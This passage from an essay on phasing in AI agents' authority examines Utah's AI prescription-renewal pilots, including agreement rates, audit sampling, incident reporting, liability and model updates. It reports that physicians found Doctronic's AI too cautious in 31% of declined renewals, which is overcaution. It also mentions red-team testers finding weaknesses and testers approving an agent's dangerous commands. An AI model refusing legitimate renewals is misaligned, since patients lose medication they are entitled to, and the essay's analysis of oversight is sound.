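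| Agreement needed to advance | 95% | No figure in the original agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

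The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. In a fairer test, the second physician would also review some of the renewals that the first had approved.

When the AI declined to renew a prescription and passed the case to a physician, the physicians agreed with that decision 69% of the time and thought the AI was too cautious 31% of the time. Too much caution is the safer mistake, but a patient waiting for a physician may run out of blood-pressure tablets.

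In a spring 2026 update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping anyone.

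These results are encouraging, but they come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The results also come from a stage in which a physician authorised every renewal, so they don't show what happens when nobody checks first. Doctronic was still in that stage in August.

### Why the pass mark has to come first

Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed Legion's 98% requirement, but that doesn't necessarily make its AI worse than Legion's. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two good physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, even an excellent AI would probably fail a 98% test that compared it with only one of them.

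Before the pilot starts, regulators therefore need to decide what agreement rate an AI must reach, whose opinion counts, and how to treat a request for more information. Otherwise the company can wait for the results and then report whichever figure looks better.

The number of cases also matters. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, and an AI whose true agreement rate was 97% would still pass that test by luck about 13% of the time. It would almost never pass the next test, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000. But physicians review those 1,000 decisions only after they have gone to pharmacies.

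Agreement rates also treat a needless question the same as a missed drug interaction. Nolla's rule that its AI must not miss a single hard stop partly fixes this. An AI that agreed with physicians 99% of the time could still fail for prescribing to a pregnant patient.

### What happens after the checks loosen?

Sampling can miss a fault for a long time. Suppose physicians check a random 10% of prescriptions and a fault affects 20 patients. The chance that none of those patients is in the sample is

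$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

With a 5% sample, it rises to 36%. Regulators therefore also need reports of harm from patients, pharmacists and the companies.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send the state a monthly report and disclose any complaint or harmful outcome it learns about. The report includes how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, so the state can calculate a failure rate, which outsiders can't do for Muse or dots. But the disclosure rule covers only harm that Doctronic knows about. A patient who has a stroke after a bad renewal may never tell the company, and a hospital may not connect the stroke to the renewal. Linking the pilot to hospital records would catch more of these cases.

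The rules are stricter for pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's. Companies must report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then loses its authority to act alone, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. This is a sensible default because the state doesn't have to prove the AI was at fault before restoring the checks.

A regulator can't apply a rule like this if a company hides what happened. California also grants self-driving cars permission in stages. In October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the state suspended the company's driverless permits. One of its reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

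Utah also decides in advance who is responsible for mistakes. Each prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name, and patients keep their right to sue. The companies must carry insurance that covers the AI's medical errors or arrange to pay for them themselves. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This gives patients much better protection than OpenAI offers a dot's user. But an injured patient would be safer relying on an insurer than on a young company that has chosen to pay claims itself.

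### Does a new model keep the old one's authority?

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. That might well improve the system, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version, and the extra renewals would be ones the AI had previously classed as doubtful.

Under its original agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep updating its AI, but the agreement doesn't appear to require a return to closer review when the AI changes. The agreement does require written approval to change the pilot's safety plan, which may cover some updates. The state's presentation to the medical board suggests checking for changes in a model's behaviour as part of a possible long-term oversight system.

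The maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, listing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, while other significant changes need a new review. An agent's maker could similarly agree in advance that a new button needs only a quick check and a new model needs a full test.

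To test a new version, the company could run 1,000 old cases through both it and the previous version, then have physicians review only those where the answers differ. If 3% differ, they would review 30 cases. This wouldn't catch mistakes that both versions make. It also wouldn't fully test a model that asks patients questions, because the new version may ask something that the old patients never answered. The company would therefore still need a short period in which physicians approve the new version's decisions before they take effect.

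Certification companies could run such tests for other kinds of agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for business agents with independent testing and insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent properly, though it will care most about the losses its policy covers. A certificate would be most useful to consumers if it listed the exact version and tasks tested.

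*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, goes further and proposes matching an agent's authority to how serious a task is, how easily someone can check the result, and whether a mistake can be undone. Permissions would shrink automatically if the agent's record got worse. The paper doesn't test whether this design works. The record can get worse only if someone detects the agent's mistakes, so the scheme would work better for deliveries that never arrive than for poor financial advice.

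### How fast should authority grow?

Some people want to widen access now because many patients would otherwise get no care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that as many as 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. An AI can't fix some of those difficulties, such as the price of the drug. Still, if the AI would have kept people on their medicine, every month of delay harms them. The argument is strongest for patients who would otherwise go without care, and Utah doesn't yet know how many of the pilots' users are in that position.

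Others want better evidence first. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that the Doctronic pilot had meaningful safeguards. But it found limited evidence from before the launch and unresolved questions about accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state kept the pilot running and later set up a joint working group with the board.

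The critics are right that the pilots mainly measure whether the AI agrees with physicians, not whether patients do better. A randomised trial could measure patient outcomes without keeping the AI from everyone. Suppose 30% of patients currently run out of their medicine at least once a year, and the AI could reduce this to 25%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for trial sizes, each group would need about 1,276 patients. The state could offer the AI to half of about 2,550 volunteers and let the others join a year later. The trial would include roughly twice as many people as Doctronic's first two stages originally covered. It would be far too small to detect rare deaths, but it could show whether there is a benefit worth taking risks for.

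A third view is that people should keep some decisions even if an AI makes fewer mistakes. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers shouldn't replace people in roles that depend on respect and understanding, such as a judge or a psychiatrist. European data protection law gives this idea some legal support by granting people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

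Utah's AI office disagrees, at least about medicine. It says "nothing is excluded forever" and that it requires more evidence as the possible harm increases. More evidence wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a patient is owed a human decision about matters such as ending life support. But formally putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a human decision, as the testers who approved Claude Code's dangerous commands showed. If a decision is to stay with people, they need the time and information to make it.

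These views fit some decisions better than others. An agent does not need to pass a randomised trial before it is allowed to buy milk, but a shortage of psychiatrists would not justify giving an agent the power to commit someone to hospital.

### Three delegations

Someone who spends under $100 a week on groceries could give an agent authority in stages without help from a regulator. Suppose a typical mistake costs $20, and a two-minute check, worth $1 of the user's time, catches 80% of mistakes. Under the earlier formula, checking stops being worthwhile when the agent gets fewer than 6.25% of orders wrong. About 48 orders without a mistake, or less than a year of weekly shopping, would support an error rate that low. The user could approve each of those orders, then let the agent shop alone under a $100 cap, and go back to approving orders for a while after a major update. Someone with a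 serious nut allergy should keep checking the ingredients, because a mistake could do far more harm than a $20 loss.

Letting an agent renew prescriptions requires evidence from many patients, which only a company or a health system can collect. The authority to alert a relative in a crisis is even harder to earn, because a message that reveals someone's suicidal thoughts can't be taken back.

| | Grocery orders under $100 | Prescription renewal | Alerting a relative in a crisis |
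|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | About 50 clean orders from the same shop, and more after a major update | At least 250 reviewed renewals per group of medicines, a pass mark set in advance, independent review and follow-up of patients' health | The share of alerts that are right, the share of emergencies missed, and a trial showing that alerts lead to help without causing more harm |
| Who answers for errors | Mostly the user, though the shop may accept returns | In Utah, the company and a named physician, backed by insurance or the company's own funds | Unclear for a mistaken or missed alert |
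| How to undo a mistake | Cancel, return or refund the order | A pharmacist or physician can stop it before the patient takes the drug, but some harm afterwards is permanent | Send a correction, though the relative will still know |
| Stage reached today | Agents can order, usually with the user's approval each time | As of August 2026, a physician still authorised every Doctronic renewal | OpenAI's Trusted Contact is at the first stage, with staff reviewing each case before an alert goes out |
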